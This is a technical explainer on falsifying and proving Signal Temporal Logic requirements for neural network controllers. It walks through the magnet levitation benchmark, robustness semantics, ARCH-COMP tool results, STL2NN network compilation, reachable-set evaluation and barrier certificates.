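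In one of the models, a neural network controller levitates a magnet above an electromagnet. The model's only input is a reference signal, Ref, which gives the magnet's target position and may vary between 1 and 3. Its output is the magnet's actual position, Pos. Trajectories differ because the reference signal varies, whereas in the pendulum and navigation benchmarks they differ because the starting state varies. The requirement therefore has to hold for every permitted reference signal.

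### The formula, clause by clause

Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give the requirement as follows, with a box and a diamond in place of $\mathbf{G}$ and $\mathbf{F}$:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[1,37]}\Bigl(|Pos-Ref|>\alpha+\beta|Ref|\;\rightarrow\;\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\,\neg\bigl(\alpha+\beta|Ref|\le|Pos-Ref|\bigr)\Bigr)$$

with $\alpha=0.005$ and $\beta=0.03$. The quantity $\alpha+\beta|Ref|$ is a tolerance, which is 0.035 when the reference is 1 and 0.095 when it is 3. Read aloud, the formula goes:

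- At every time from second 1 to second 37,
- if the magnet is further from the reference than the tolerance allows,
- then at some time within the next 2 seconds
- a full second begins during which the magnet stays within the tolerance.

The times add up to $37+2+1=40$ seconds, which is the length of a run.

The requirement needs both "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$) and "always" ($\mathbf{G}$). A magnet that swings through the tolerance band twice a second would satisfy "eventually" alone without ever settling. "Always" alone would be too strong, because the magnet cannot jump to a new position when the reference does. The order also matters, because $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}$ requires the magnet to eventually stay within the tolerance for one second, while the swinging magnet would satisfy $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}$.

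For the same reason, no single goal set and unsafe set of magnet states can replace the formula. A magnet 0.2 away from its reference is acceptable half a second after a jump but not if it has been unsettled for three seconds, so whether that state is safe depends on timing. Reaching the tolerance band once does not complete the task either, because the magnet must settle again after the next jump.

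An engineer could still define an unsafe set by adding two clocks to the state, much as the pendulum example added a clock for total time. One clock starts when the magnet leaves the tolerance band and resets once the magnet has spent a full second inside. The other times that second. Apart from borderline cases, the unsafe states are those in which the first clock has passed 3 seconds. The STL formula expresses the same requirement without changing the model.

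### Robustness values

To guide the search, a tool needs to know how close a run came to violating the formula. The robustness value $\rho(\varphi,t)$ measures this. Its definition follows the structure of the formula:

$$\rho(x\le c,\,t)=c-x(t),\qquad \rho(x\ge c,\,t)=x(t)-c,\qquad \rho(\neg\varphi,\,t)=-\rho(\varphi,\,t),$$

$$\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\,t)=\min\bigl(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\rho(\varphi_2,t)\bigr),\qquad \rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2,\,t)=\max\bigl(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\rho(\varphi_2,t)\bigr),$$

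$$\rho(\mathbf{G}_I\varphi,\,t)=\min_{t'\in t+I}\rho(\varphi,t'),\qquad \rho(\mathbf{F}_I\varphi,\,t)=\max_{t'\in t+I}\rho(\varphi,t').$$

"And" and "always" take the minimum because one failure makes them false. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success makes them true. Strict and non-strict comparisons have the same values. The signal satisfies the formula if the value at time 0 is positive and violates it if the value is negative. If the value is zero, the signal may satisfy or violate the formula.

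Take a signal with four samples:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| $1-x$ | **0.1** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| $0.5-x$ | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | **0.2** |

"Always $x\le1$" has the value 0.1, the smallest number in its row, and "eventually $x\le0.5$" has the value 0.2, the largest in its row. Their conjunction has the smaller value, 0.1, so the signal would still satisfy it if every sample changed by less than 0.1.

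For the magnet, let $m(t)=\alpha+\beta|Ref(t)|-|Pos(t)-Ref(t)|$ be the unused part of the tolerance. An implication is false only if its premise is true and its conclusion false, so it becomes a maximum, and the value of the whole formula is

$$\min_{t\in[1,37]}\;\max\Bigl(m(t),\;\max_{s\in[t,t+2]}\;\min_{r\in[s,s+1]}m(r)\Bigr).$$

Suppose the reference is 2, so the tolerance is 0.065, and the magnet is 0.2 away from it at some moment. Then $m=-0.135$. If the largest error in the best second that follows is 0.05, the value for this moment is $0.065-0.05=0.015$. If the largest error is 0.08, the value is −0.015 and the run violates the formula.

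The competition also includes a version with $\beta=0.04$, which widens the tolerance by 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the reference. Robustness is computed using minimums and maximums, so every run's robustness value also rises by 0.01 to 0.03. Any run that violates the version with the wider tolerance therefore violates the original too.

### How the tools search

A tool first has to describe the reference signal by a few numbers, usually its values at certain control points. It then runs the model on one choice of numbers and computes the robustness value of the output. If the value is negative, the tool has found a violation and stops. Otherwise it chooses new numbers, aiming for a lower value. The five tools with results on the magnet in 2026 make this choice in different ways:

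- ARIsTEO fits a fast approximate model to a few simulations, searches for violations there and checks each one on the original model.
- ATheNA combines the robustness value with a score that its developers write by hand for each requirement. For the magnet, the score favours a low reference at 20 seconds and has 80 percent of the weight.
- ForeSee uses tree search to decide which part of the formula to attack, and then a numerical optimiser to attack it.
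- GLLMPro gives OpenAI's GPT-5 language model the requirement and the robustness values of earlier runs, and asks it for up to eight new candidates at a time.
- Ψ-TaLiRo fits a statistical model to the robustness values and uses it to decide where to sample next.

The competition has two versions of the input rules. In instance 1, each group chooses the shape of its signals within limits. For the magnet, jumps in the reference must be at least 3 seconds apart. Without such a limit, the formula could be impossible to satisfy, because a reference with a large jump every 0.9 seconds would leave no full second in which any magnet could stay within the tolerance. In instance 2, the reference consists of exactly three constant segments. If the segment lengths are fixed, three numbers between 1 and 3 determine the whole signal.

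The shape of the reference signal can change what the magnet must do to satisfy the requirement. In instance 1, Ψ-TaLiRo joins its control points with a smooth curve, so the reference may keep moving. The formula compares the magnet's position with the current reference, so a magnet that always trails slightly behind can violate it even if the reference never jumps. The benchmark's verbal description covers only the case where the reference changes and the magnet then stabilises.

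Ernst and colleagues wrote that the signals in instance 2 were fixed so that tools could be compared. They also reported the objection that, for optimisation-based tools, this compares only the optimisers.

### Checking the reported violations

Each group runs its tool on its own computers and submits the input signal and verdict from every trial, along with the robustness value and the output if available. A separate program then checks that the input is within the permitted range and that the verdict is correct and consistent with the robustness value. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes the first such independent check, which uncovered configuration errors and differences in the computations.

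Some rejections have harmless causes. In a fuel control benchmark, the throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs met this limit, but some were so close to it that exporting them to a text file rounded them up to 61.2, and the checker rejected them.

Other rejections arise from differences in how the formula is interpreted. FalCAuN, another participant, evaluates formulas only at sampled points, so it can report that an "eventually" requirement was violated when the awaited event happened between samples. The checker does not confirm these violations.

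The checker did not confirm the magnet violations that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, inspected the rejected cases by hand and found that the violations were real. They could not find the fault in the checker, whose developer had not taken part that year. The checker did confirm the magnet violations from ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo in 2026, so the evidence that the controller violates its requirement does not depend on the disputed cases.

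### Results on the magnet

Every tool had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. Each cell gives the number of successful trials and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials.

| Tool | $\beta=0.03$, instance 1 | $\beta=0.03$, instance 2 | $\beta=0.04$, instance 1 | $\beta=0.04$, instance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) | No result | No result |
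| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 10 (129.2) | 0 | 4 (357.8) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 10 (52.9) | 0 | 1 (305.0) |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 10 (126.6) | 9 (326.1) | 5 (808.8) |
| GLLMPro | No result | 10 (158.2) | No result | 10 (170.1) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 0 |

The controller violates the requirement, and it still does so with the wider tolerance.

The means can mislead because they leave out failed trials. ARIsTEO has the best mean in the first column, 25.0, but seven of its ten trials found no violation. If those seven used their full budgets, ARIsTEO ran about 3,500 simulations for each violation it found.

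With free signals, random sampling needed fewer simulations on average than any of the three guided tools that always succeeded. This may be partly because the groups searched different sets of signals. With three fixed segments, all five guided tools beat random sampling.

Ψ-TaLiRo found no violations for $\beta=0.04$, but it spread one budget of 1,500 simulations over all the requirements of a model, while the other tools had 1,500 for each requirement. Its results are also from the 2025 edition. FReaK was the strongest tool on the magnet that year but was not in the 2026 edition. It found violations of the $\beta=0.04$ version in all ten trials of both instances, averaging 30.9 simulations on one and 534.0 on the other.

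### What a violation proves, and what a failed search does not

One confirmed violation shows that the requirement fails for at least one permitted reference signal in the Simulink model, within the model's numerical accuracy. Whether a real magnet would also violate the requirement depends on how good the model is.

A violation also reveals a fault only if the formula describes what the controller should do. In 2021, Ernst and colleagues added another magnet requirement to test how tools handle several conditions joined by "and". Its reference stays between 1.95 and 2.05, and one condition is $\mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}(Pos>3.2)$, so the magnet must overshoot its target by more than 1 within the first second. A controller that took the magnet straight to 2 would violate this requirement, even though nobody would call that a fault.

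A failed search proves much less than a successful one. ARIsTEO and ATheNA ran twenty trials on the $\beta=0.04$ version with free signals, up to 30,000 simulations in all, and found no violation. ForeSee found one in nine trials out of ten. ARIsTEO and ATheNA may have searched a set of signals that contained no violation, and their results could not have shown this.

The steam condenser benchmark, whose controller is a recurrent neural network, shows even more clearly that a controller can violate its requirement even when tools find no violation. The pressure has to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. In 2025, FReaK found a violation in each of its ten trials, after 45 simulations on average, and the checker confirmed them. No tool that tried the benchmark in 2026 found one.

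The same ambiguity affects comparisons between controllers. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) ran S-TaLiRo, the MATLAB predecessor of Ψ-TaLiRo, on three systems with both traditional and neural network controllers. The tool found violations in an average of 26.25 out of 30 runs for the traditional controllers and 18.25 for the networks. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that the networks' complexity makes the tool less effective, but the same results could occur if the networks violated their requirements for fewer inputs. The experiment does show that individual searches miss violations. For one of the networks controlling a steam condenser, 24 of the 30 runs found a violation, so the other six missed one.

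Random sampling at least supports a statistical claim. If 1,500 independent random inputs produce no violation, we can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.2 percent of inputs violate the requirement. The bound applies only to the signal type and sampling distribution used, and it does not exclude rare violations. A guided search does not directly give such a bound because its samples are not independent.

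Part-X, a second search method in Ψ-TaLiRo, is designed to provide bounds anyway. It divides up the input space and estimates how much of it violates the requirement. For the magnet with three segments, the 95 percent interval for the violating fraction runs from 0 to 13.6 percent. Random sampling needed 277 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests a fraction of about 0.4 percent, within that interval.

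The bounds look unreliable elsewhere. For one requirement on an automatic gearbox, Part-X puts the upper bound at zero, even though it found a violation in all ten trials and random sampling needed only 74 simulations on average to find one. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these bounds in depth. Ruling out violations altogether requires a proof of the formula.

### What minimum and maximum hide

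A robustness value reduces a whole trajectory, 40 seconds of movement for the magnet, to one number that often depends on a single moment. For the conjunction above, the sequences (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3) both have the value 0.1 because the first sample determines it. Changing only the later samples may therefore leave the value unchanged, which gives a search no information about what to try next.

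An average would use every moment but could give the wrong verdict. If the margins of an "always" formula are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and −0.1, their average is 0.5, yet the signal violates the formula. It makes more sense to keep using the formula to decide whether a run is a violation and to give the search better guidance. CRLFal, introduced in 2026, does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the search after every step of a run according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation.

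CRLFal has no results on the magnet. On a gearbox requirement that the car stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, it found a violation in all ten trials, using 30.7 simulations on average, while random sampling never found one. Part-X needed 30.5 simulations on the same requirement with ordinary robustness values instead of richer guidance, so the choice of optimiser may matter as much as the lost information.

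The second objection concerns units. Another gearbox requirement says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Its robustness value is

$$\max\bigl(\omega_{\max}-3000,\;35-v_{\max}\bigr),$$

where $\omega_{\max}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the highest engine speed and car speed in the two time windows. A violation needs both terms to be negative. Suppose a run reaches 3,400 revolutions and a speed of 30. The value is $\max(400, 5)=400$, and the search learns nothing about the car's speed until the engine is within 5 revolutions of the limit. With engine speed in thousands of revolutions, the value is $\max(0.4, 5)=5$, and now the engine speed is hidden. The verdict is the same in both units, but the search goes in different directions.

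Dividing each signal by its typical range reduces the problem, but someone has to choose the ranges. ForeSee avoids the comparison by working on one part of the formula at a time. It uses the robustness value only for that part and true or false values for the rest.

With the fixed type of input, ForeSee needed 108, 252 and 149 simulations on average for this requirement and two similar ones, while random sampling needed 157, 472 and 327. Both found a violation in every trial. Ψ-TaLiRo's main method and ARIsTEO, which use ordinary robustness values, needed more simulations than random sampling on all three requirements and failed in some trials. These tools differ in much more than their treatment of units, so the comparison only suggests that differences in scale caused the worse results. Such differences are hardly a problem in the magnet formula, because every term is a position in the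 same unit.

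## Proving an STL formula instead of testing it

To rule out violations, which the failed searches on the steam condenser could not do, a tool has to prove the formula for every trajectory from the initial set. No algorithm can do this for every system, because static verification of STL is undecidable, as *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes. In many practical cases a proof is still possible. One approach turns the formula into extra layers of a neural network and computes bounds on the output. Another evaluates the formula on reachable sets. (The tool in *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* takes a third route and translates the problem into a first-order formula for a logic solver.)

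### The robustness value as a ReLU network

A robustness value consists of nested minimums and maximums, and a ReLU unit can compute either:

$$\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad \max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, the ReLU returns $a-b$, so the first expression equals $b$ and the second equals $a$. Otherwise the ReLU returns zero, so the first expression equals $a$ and the second equals $b$.

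For the earlier signal 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and the formula "always $x\le1$ and eventually $x\le0.5$", the margins for "always" are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The first layer takes the minimum of each pair, giving 0.1 and 0.6, and the second layer takes the minimum of those, giving 0.1. The margins for "eventually" are −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Two layers of maximums reduce them to −0.1 and 0.2, then to 0.2. The minimum of the two results, 0.1 and 0.2, is 0.1, which is the robustness value of the conjunction.

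Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, call this construction STL2NN. The network needs no training because the formula determines its weights. Comparing values in pairs keeps the network shallow. For example, "always" over 101 samples needs only seven rounds of minimums. The construction requires a bounded horizon and conditions that are linear in the state. Staying outside a box satisfies the linearity requirement because it means that at least one of several linear inequalities holds, and the network computes "or" as a maximum.

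Their version uses four ReLU units for each minimum:

$$\min(a,b)=\tfrac12\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\bigr].$$

The first two terms add up to $a+b$ and the last two to $-|a-b|$. For a maximum, the last two terms change sign. (The paper's printed formula for the maximum multiplies matrices whose sizes do not fit together, so anyone implementing it should use the signs instead.)

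### One network for the whole loop

STL2NN takes a trajectory as its input. Hashemi and colleagues generate this trajectory with a second network, which they place in front of STL2NN and call a trapezium network. It has one block per time step, and each block contains a copy of the controller and a copy of the plant model. Each block passes on all the earlier states and appends the next one, so the network gets wider from block to block.

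The combined network takes an initial state $s_0$ and returns a single number $R_\varphi(s_0)$, the robustness value of the trajectory that starts there. The requirement becomes

$$R_\varphi(s_0)>0\quad\text{for every } s_0 \text{ in the initial set}.$$

This is a single-pass property because the network now contains the plant, the number of steps and the formula. A VNN-LIB 1.0 query would need only the bounds of the initial set and the assertion that Y_0 is at most 0. If the query is unsatisfiable, every trajectory of the model satisfies the formula at the sample times.

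The drawback is that the specification is harder to read. The deadline and the obstacle are now weights in the network file, and a reader of the query sees only that some output must be positive.

The construction gives a pure ReLU network only if the plant is linear or is itself a ReLU network. For each nonlinear plant, Hashemi and colleagues therefore generated up to 1.5 million transitions from the known equations and trained a small ReLU network to predict the next state.

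### What the experiments proved

Hashemi and colleagues bounded the robustness value in two ways. The exact method follows the set of initial states through the network and splits it wherever a ReLU's input can be positive for some states and negative for others. The network is linear on each piece, so the method finds the true range of robustness values, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The approximate method avoids splitting and returns a range that may be wider than the true one.

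Two of the systems are small nonlinear plants with reach-avoid requirements. In the first, the state must be in a goal region at some step from 75 to 100 and stay out of two unsafe regions from step 1 to step 100. The third system is a car that follows another. If the distance between the cars falls below a safe value at any step from 0 to 50, that distance must exceed a slightly larger value within three steps.

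| System | Steps | Layers for trajectory and formula | Exact range and time | Approximate range and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 100 | 900 + 15 | 0.0150 to 0.0161, 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256, 35 s |
| Three state variables | 50 | 400 + 14 | 0.00576 to 0.00581, 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136, 43 s |
| Car following, learned plant | 53 | 265 + 9 | 15.9 to 38.5, 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7, 24 s |
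| Car following, linear plant | 53 | 159 + 9 | 17.1 to 39.0, 139 s | 17.1 to 39.0, 5.5 s |

The 900 layers come from nine hidden layers per step, six in the controller and three in the plant model. So almost all of the depth comes from the loop rather than the formula.

For the first two systems, the paper marks the approximate runs as not verified because their ranges include negative numbers. The exact runs show that no trajectory of the model has a negative value, so the negative numbers come from the approximation, just as an enclosure can touch an obstacle that no trajectory reaches.

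The car almost certainly satisfies the formula by never getting too close. With a lower bound of 15.9, a car below the safe distance would have to gain about 18 units on that distance within three steps, or 0.3 seconds, which no ordinary car could do. The proof is therefore not evidence of how well the controller recovers.

Small changes in a formula can make verification much slower or change its result. On a toy system with two state variables, Hashemi and colleagues required the state to visit one region and then another, and the exact method took 78 seconds. With a third region in between, it took 1,955 seconds, and with a fourth, 2,369 seconds. They then changed the last time window from 8–9 steps after the previous visit to 9–10 steps. The robustness range became −0.327 to 0.104. Because the method is exact, the negative lower bound disproves the requirement for the model.

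Splitting the initial set helps here too. One requirement was that a linear plant stay within smaller and smaller regions up to step 60. Proving this for the full initial set took too long, but after the set was split into 25 pieces, each piece took between 6 and 3,199 seconds, for a total of about 4.3 hours.

### Controllers with smooth activations

The exact method does not work for smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. For these, Hashemi and colleagues compute an upper bound $L$ on how fast $R_\varphi$ can change as the initial state moves. They then evaluate $R_\varphi$ at the corners of a box of initial states. A corner with a negative value is a counterexample. If the smallest corner value is 0.1 and $L$ is 0.5, $R_\varphi$ stays positive within a distance of 0.2 from that corner, so a box with a diagonal below 0.2 contains no violation. If the box is larger, the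 algorithm splits it and checks the smaller boxes.

The paper calls the method sound and complete, but the method can keep splitting forever if the lowest value in the initial set is exactly zero. It also depends on a good bound $L$, and the bounds for general nonlinear differential equations were too loose to give any result.

Verifying a toy example with five hidden neurons in the controller and five in the plant took 90 seconds and three rounds of splitting. A quadrotor, which had to reach one of two regions within 20 steps (one second of flight) and avoid a third, took much longer. Its initial set consisted of 64 boxes, and verifying each one took about 125 minutes on average.

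### The error of the learned plant

All these proofs, except those for linear plants, are about the trained plant model. The theorem has no term for the difference between that model and the equations it imitates, or between those equations and a real machine.

A robustness margin can absorb some error. Suppose the model's prediction for each state variable is off by at most $e$ per step, and the loop multiplies an existing error by at most $c$ from one step to the next. After $k$ steps the error is at most

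$$e\,(1+c+c^2+\dots+c^{k-1}).$$

If the regions are boxes, the robustness value changes by no more than the largest error in any variable. For the first system, with a margin of 0.015 over 100 steps, the proof carries over to the original difference equation under these conditions:

| Growth per step, $c$ | Largest total error | Permitted error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $10\,e$ | 0.0015 |
| 1 | $100\,e$ | 0.00015 |
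| 1.05 | $2610\,e$ | 0.000006 |

So the answer depends heavily on whether the loop damps errors. Training does not provide $e$, because $e$ must bound the error at every state and command that the trajectories pass through, and a low average error over a million samples still allows a large error in a few places.

The car can tolerate far more error. If errors neither grow nor shrink, its margin of 15.9 allows an error of about 0.09 per step in every variable. The linear version drops a small friction term and needs no learned plant, and its similar margin supports the result.

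Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, include the error in the analysis. They model the plant as

$$x_{t+1}=N_f(x_t,u_t)+\epsilon_t$$

with a known bound on $\epsilon_t$, and enlarge the computed set by that bound at every step. The proof then covers the true plant if the bound is right, but they assume the bound and do not derive it. Their controllers are ordinary programs, such as the code that opens and closes the valves of a water tank, so the paper does not test the method on neural controllers.

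Tsujio and colleagues also replaced the ReLU encoding of the formula. That encoding is exact, but they found that computed bounds on deep ReLU networks become too loose to use. In the water tank example, the reachable sets they computed for ReLU plant models had 4 to 70 times the volume that random sampling suggested. Hashemi and colleagues' exact method does not have this problem, but it took more than 30 times as long as their approximate method on the first two systems.

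The replacement approximates the absolute value in $\min(a,b)=\tfrac12(a+b-|a-b|)$ by a polynomial in Bernstein form, whose coefficients directly bound its range. On $[-1,1]$, the degree-2 polynomial is $(1+z^2)/2$, which equals $|z|$ at both ends but is 0.5 at zero. The approximate minimum of two equal numbers is therefore 0.25 too low, and the approximate maximum is 0.25 too high. Higher degrees reduce the error. Tsujio and colleagues widen the final robustness range by a bound on the total approximation error before they classify it.

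A range above zero means safe, a range below zero means unsafe, and a range that contains zero means uncertain. Only the uncertain cases go to a falsification tool, which leaves it fewer cases to search. This reportedly cuts the time to find violations by up to 98.27 percent.

### Formulas on reachable sets

Reachability tools can prove STL formulas without encoding them as networks, by evaluating each formula on the sets they compute. For a single state, $x\le1$ is either true or false, but for a set of states it can also be "unknown". The condition is true for $[0,0.9]$, false for $[1.1,2]$, and unknown for $[0.5,1.5]$, where some states satisfy it and others don't.

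The operators pass this value on. "Eventually" is true if its condition is true at some time in the window, false if it is false at all of them, and unknown otherwise. "Always" is true if its condition is true throughout and false if it is false at some time. For "until", consider the formula $\neg\text{unsafe}\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,3]}\,\text{goal}$ with these values:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
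| Outside the unsafe set | true | true | unknown | true |
| In the goal | false | unknown | true | false |

The formula is true under Maler and Nickovic's definition because all trajectories are in the goal at step 2 and outside the unsafe set at step 1, the only step strictly between 0 and 2. Serizawa and colleagues' definition also requires safety at step 2, where the value of the safety condition is unknown, so the result is unknown.

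A result may be unknown because the enclosure is too large, but it can also be unknown with exact sets. This happens for the vehicle whose trajectories are never all in the goal at the same step. Even "$x\le1$ or $x>1$" is unknown for the set $[0.5,1.5]$ if a tool evaluates the two halves separately. Checking the whole disjunction on the set avoids this.

An "always" formula evaluates to false only if, at some moment, every state in the computed set violates the condition. JuliaReach uses the same test to refute a requirement. If one trajectory violates the condition but many others satisfy it, the result is "unknown".

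In continuous time there are infinitely many moments to check. In 2016, Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues showed how to make the problem discrete by checking a sequence of reachable sets instead of individual trajectories. They translate STL into their reachset temporal logic, whose formulas a tool can evaluate directly on such a sequence. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses this approach for linear systems, with separate sets for the time points and for the intervals between them. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the pendulum's window from 0.5 to 1 second would need 11 sets for time points and 10 for intervals.

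The length of the unknown stretches depends on the operators. Suppose all trajectories are in the goal from second 4 to second 5, and some may be there half a second before and after. Then $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\text{goal}$ is true from second 2 to second 5, unknown for half a second on either side, and false otherwise. An unknown half-second between two stretches when all trajectories are in the goal would disappear, because the second stretch starts less than 2 seconds ahead. "Always" can lengthen unknown stretches. If safety is unknown for half a second and certain otherwise, $\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}\,\text{safe}$ is unknown for 2.5 seconds, because it is unknown whenever its 2-second window overlaps that half-second. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) computes these stretches by shifting intervals backwards in time.

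### A fourth truth value for unfinished computations

A tool may also have no verdict because it is still computing reachable sets. For $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\text{goal}$, it may have computed the sets up to second 3, none of which reaches the goal. Later sets may still provide a verdict. But if the tool has reached second 10 and some sets only overlap the goal, computing further will not help, and the tool needs smaller steps or a smaller initial set.

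Lercher and Althoff give these two kinds of uncertainty different truth values in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2024). Their algorithm updates the verdict while the reachability analysis runs, and can stop as soon as the verdict is conclusive. If all trajectories are in the goal at second 4, the analysis doesn't need to cover the last six seconds. The algorithm can refute an "always" formula early but can't prove one early, because a violation could still occur at the last moment.

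Stopping the analysis once the formula is decided can prevent failures as well as save time. Enclosures often grow as the analysis continues, so a tool that always computes the full horizon may fail on sets that weren't needed to decide the formula.

### Learned reachability functions

In *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) instead ask from which initial states some control signal can satisfy the formula, without fixing a controller. Their method, DeepSTLReach, computes a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system can reach a target in time while respecting its constraints.

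A value function $h$ describes the tube, with $h(x)<0$ for states inside. This function is the solution of a partial differential equation that takes a great deal of computation to solve when there are many state variables. Choi and colleagues solve the equation on a grid and train a network to reproduce the values, so a later query takes only one evaluation of the network.

A state can lie in the tube for each of several goals even if no trajectory from it visits them all in time. For example, a vehicle at position 0 on a line, with a top speed of 1, can reach either +1 or −1 within 2 seconds, so it lies in both tubes, but visiting both points takes 3 seconds. DeepSTLReach therefore computes a tube for each order of visits, of which there are 120 for five goals, and takes the union.

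The only formal result here is that, if $h$ solves the equation exactly, its negative region is the set of states from which the system can complete the ordered visits. The grid solution is approximate, and the trained network approximates the grid solution. The training loss penalizes the network for predicting that a state is inside the tube when the grid solution puts it outside. This makes such errors less likely but doesn't bound them, because the loss is an average over the training points. Choi and colleagues also assume no disturbances.

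An exact tube would still not verify a neural network controller, because the controller may not produce the control signal that satisfies the requirement. The tube could show that no controller can satisfy a requirement, as the hand calculation did for TORA's Euler version.

### Holding at every sample and failing in between

A cart on a rail has position $x$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $u$. The controller runs once a second and returns $u=-2v$, which two ReLU units can compute. The cart starts at $x=0.8$ with $v=1$ and must keep $x\le1$ at all times.

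During the first second the acceleration is −2, so

$$x(t)=0.8+t-t^2.$$

At the end of that second the cart is back at 0.8 with velocity −1. In the next second it moves to 0.55 and returns to 0.8 with velocity 1, and the cycle repeats. The position is 0.8 at every sample, so the sampled formula holds with a robustness value of 0.2 over any horizon. Between samples, the cart reaches 1.05, and in the first second it is beyond the limit from about 0.28 to 0.72 seconds. The sampled values are exact, so this is not a modelling error.

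Hashemi and colleagues' compiled network would return 0.2, proving the requirement at the sampled times. They state that their results apply to the discrete-time model, and they leave behaviour between samples to standard error analysis.

If the cart's acceleration never exceeds $A$ in size, its position between two samples $\Delta$ seconds apart stays within $A\Delta^2/8$ of the straight line between them. Here that bound is 0.25, which equals the cart's overshoot. Proving $x\le0.75$ at the samples would therefore prove $x\le1$ at all times. A start at 0.7 passes this stricter test, and the start at 0.8 correctly fails it. With a control period of 0.1 seconds and the same acceleration, the limit at the samples would need to be only 0.0025 below 1.

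*Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes a discrete variant of STL based on the hypothesis that physical signals have inertia, which restricts what they can do between two samples. The cart has inertia but still crosses the limit between samples, so a proof also needs a bound on how fast the signal can change.

Another remedy is to add a plant step halfway through each control period, keeping the command unchanged. The cart's peak falls exactly on the new sample, so the robustness value drops to −0.05. In general, the extra steps only narrow the gaps between samples, and they make the network deeper.

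Reachable sets for time intervals already include the states between samples. For the first second, the exact set of positions is $[0.8,1.05]$. Part of this set lies above the limit of 1, so the verdict on "always" is unknown, which avoids the false proof. With smaller time steps, the set from 0.45 to 0.55 seconds is $[1.0475,1.05]$. This set lies entirely above the limit, so the verdict changes from unknown to false.

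## Neural certificates: invariance and stability as one-step queries

The compiled networks of Hashemi and colleagues contain one copy of the loop for every time step, so they can only be used to prove requirements with a time limit. A certificate, which is a function of the state, avoids this restriction because its conditions concern a single step but imply a property of whole trajectories. One step of the loop is a fixed computation, so a solver for single-pass properties can check the conditions. VNN-COMP has included benchmarks of this kind since 2024.

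### Three conditions and an induction

Write the closed loop in discrete time as $x(k+1)=F(x(k))$, where $F$ runs the controller once and then moves the plant forward by one step. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- Start: $B(x)\le 0$ for every $x$ in the initial set.
- Separation: $B(x)>0$ for every $x$ in the unsafe set.
- Step: if $B(x)\le 0$, then $B(F(x))\le 0$.

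If such a function exists, no trajectory from the initial set ever enters the unsafe set. The proof is by induction. At step 0, the start condition gives $B(x(0))\le 0$. If $B(x(k))\le 0$ at some step $k$, the step condition gives $B(x(k+1))\le 0$. So $B$ is at most 0 at every step, and by the separation condition no state with $B(x)\le 0$ is unsafe. The proof holds for any time horizon. The states with $B(x)\le 0$ form an invariant set that contains the initial set and excludes the unsafe one.

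The controller $N(x)=-x$ from the collision avoidance section shows how this works. It produced the loop $x'=0.5x$ with one plant and $x'=1.5x$ with another, where $x'$ is the next state. Let the initial set be $[-1,1]$, let every state with $|x|>1$ be unsafe, and try $B(x)=|x|-1$. The start and separation conditions hold for both loops because they do not involve $F$. For the step condition in the first loop, take any $x$ with $|x|\le1$. Then

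$$B(0.5x)=0.5|x|-1\le-0.5,$$

so the condition holds and the loop is safe forever. In the second loop, $x=0.8$ gives $B(0.8)=-0.2$, but the next state is 1.2 and $B(1.2)=0.2$. The step condition fails.

### The query and its search region

To check the step condition with a solver, an engineer builds a network that takes $x$ and returns both $B(x)$ and $B(F(x))$. It contains the controller once, the plant step once and the certificate twice. ReLU units are enough here, since $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. The VNN-LIB 1.0 query is then short:

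```
; the region to search
(assert (>= X_0 -2.0))
(assert (<= X_0 2.0))

; B is at most 0 now
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))

; B is NOT below 0 after one step
(assert (>= Y_1 0.0))
```

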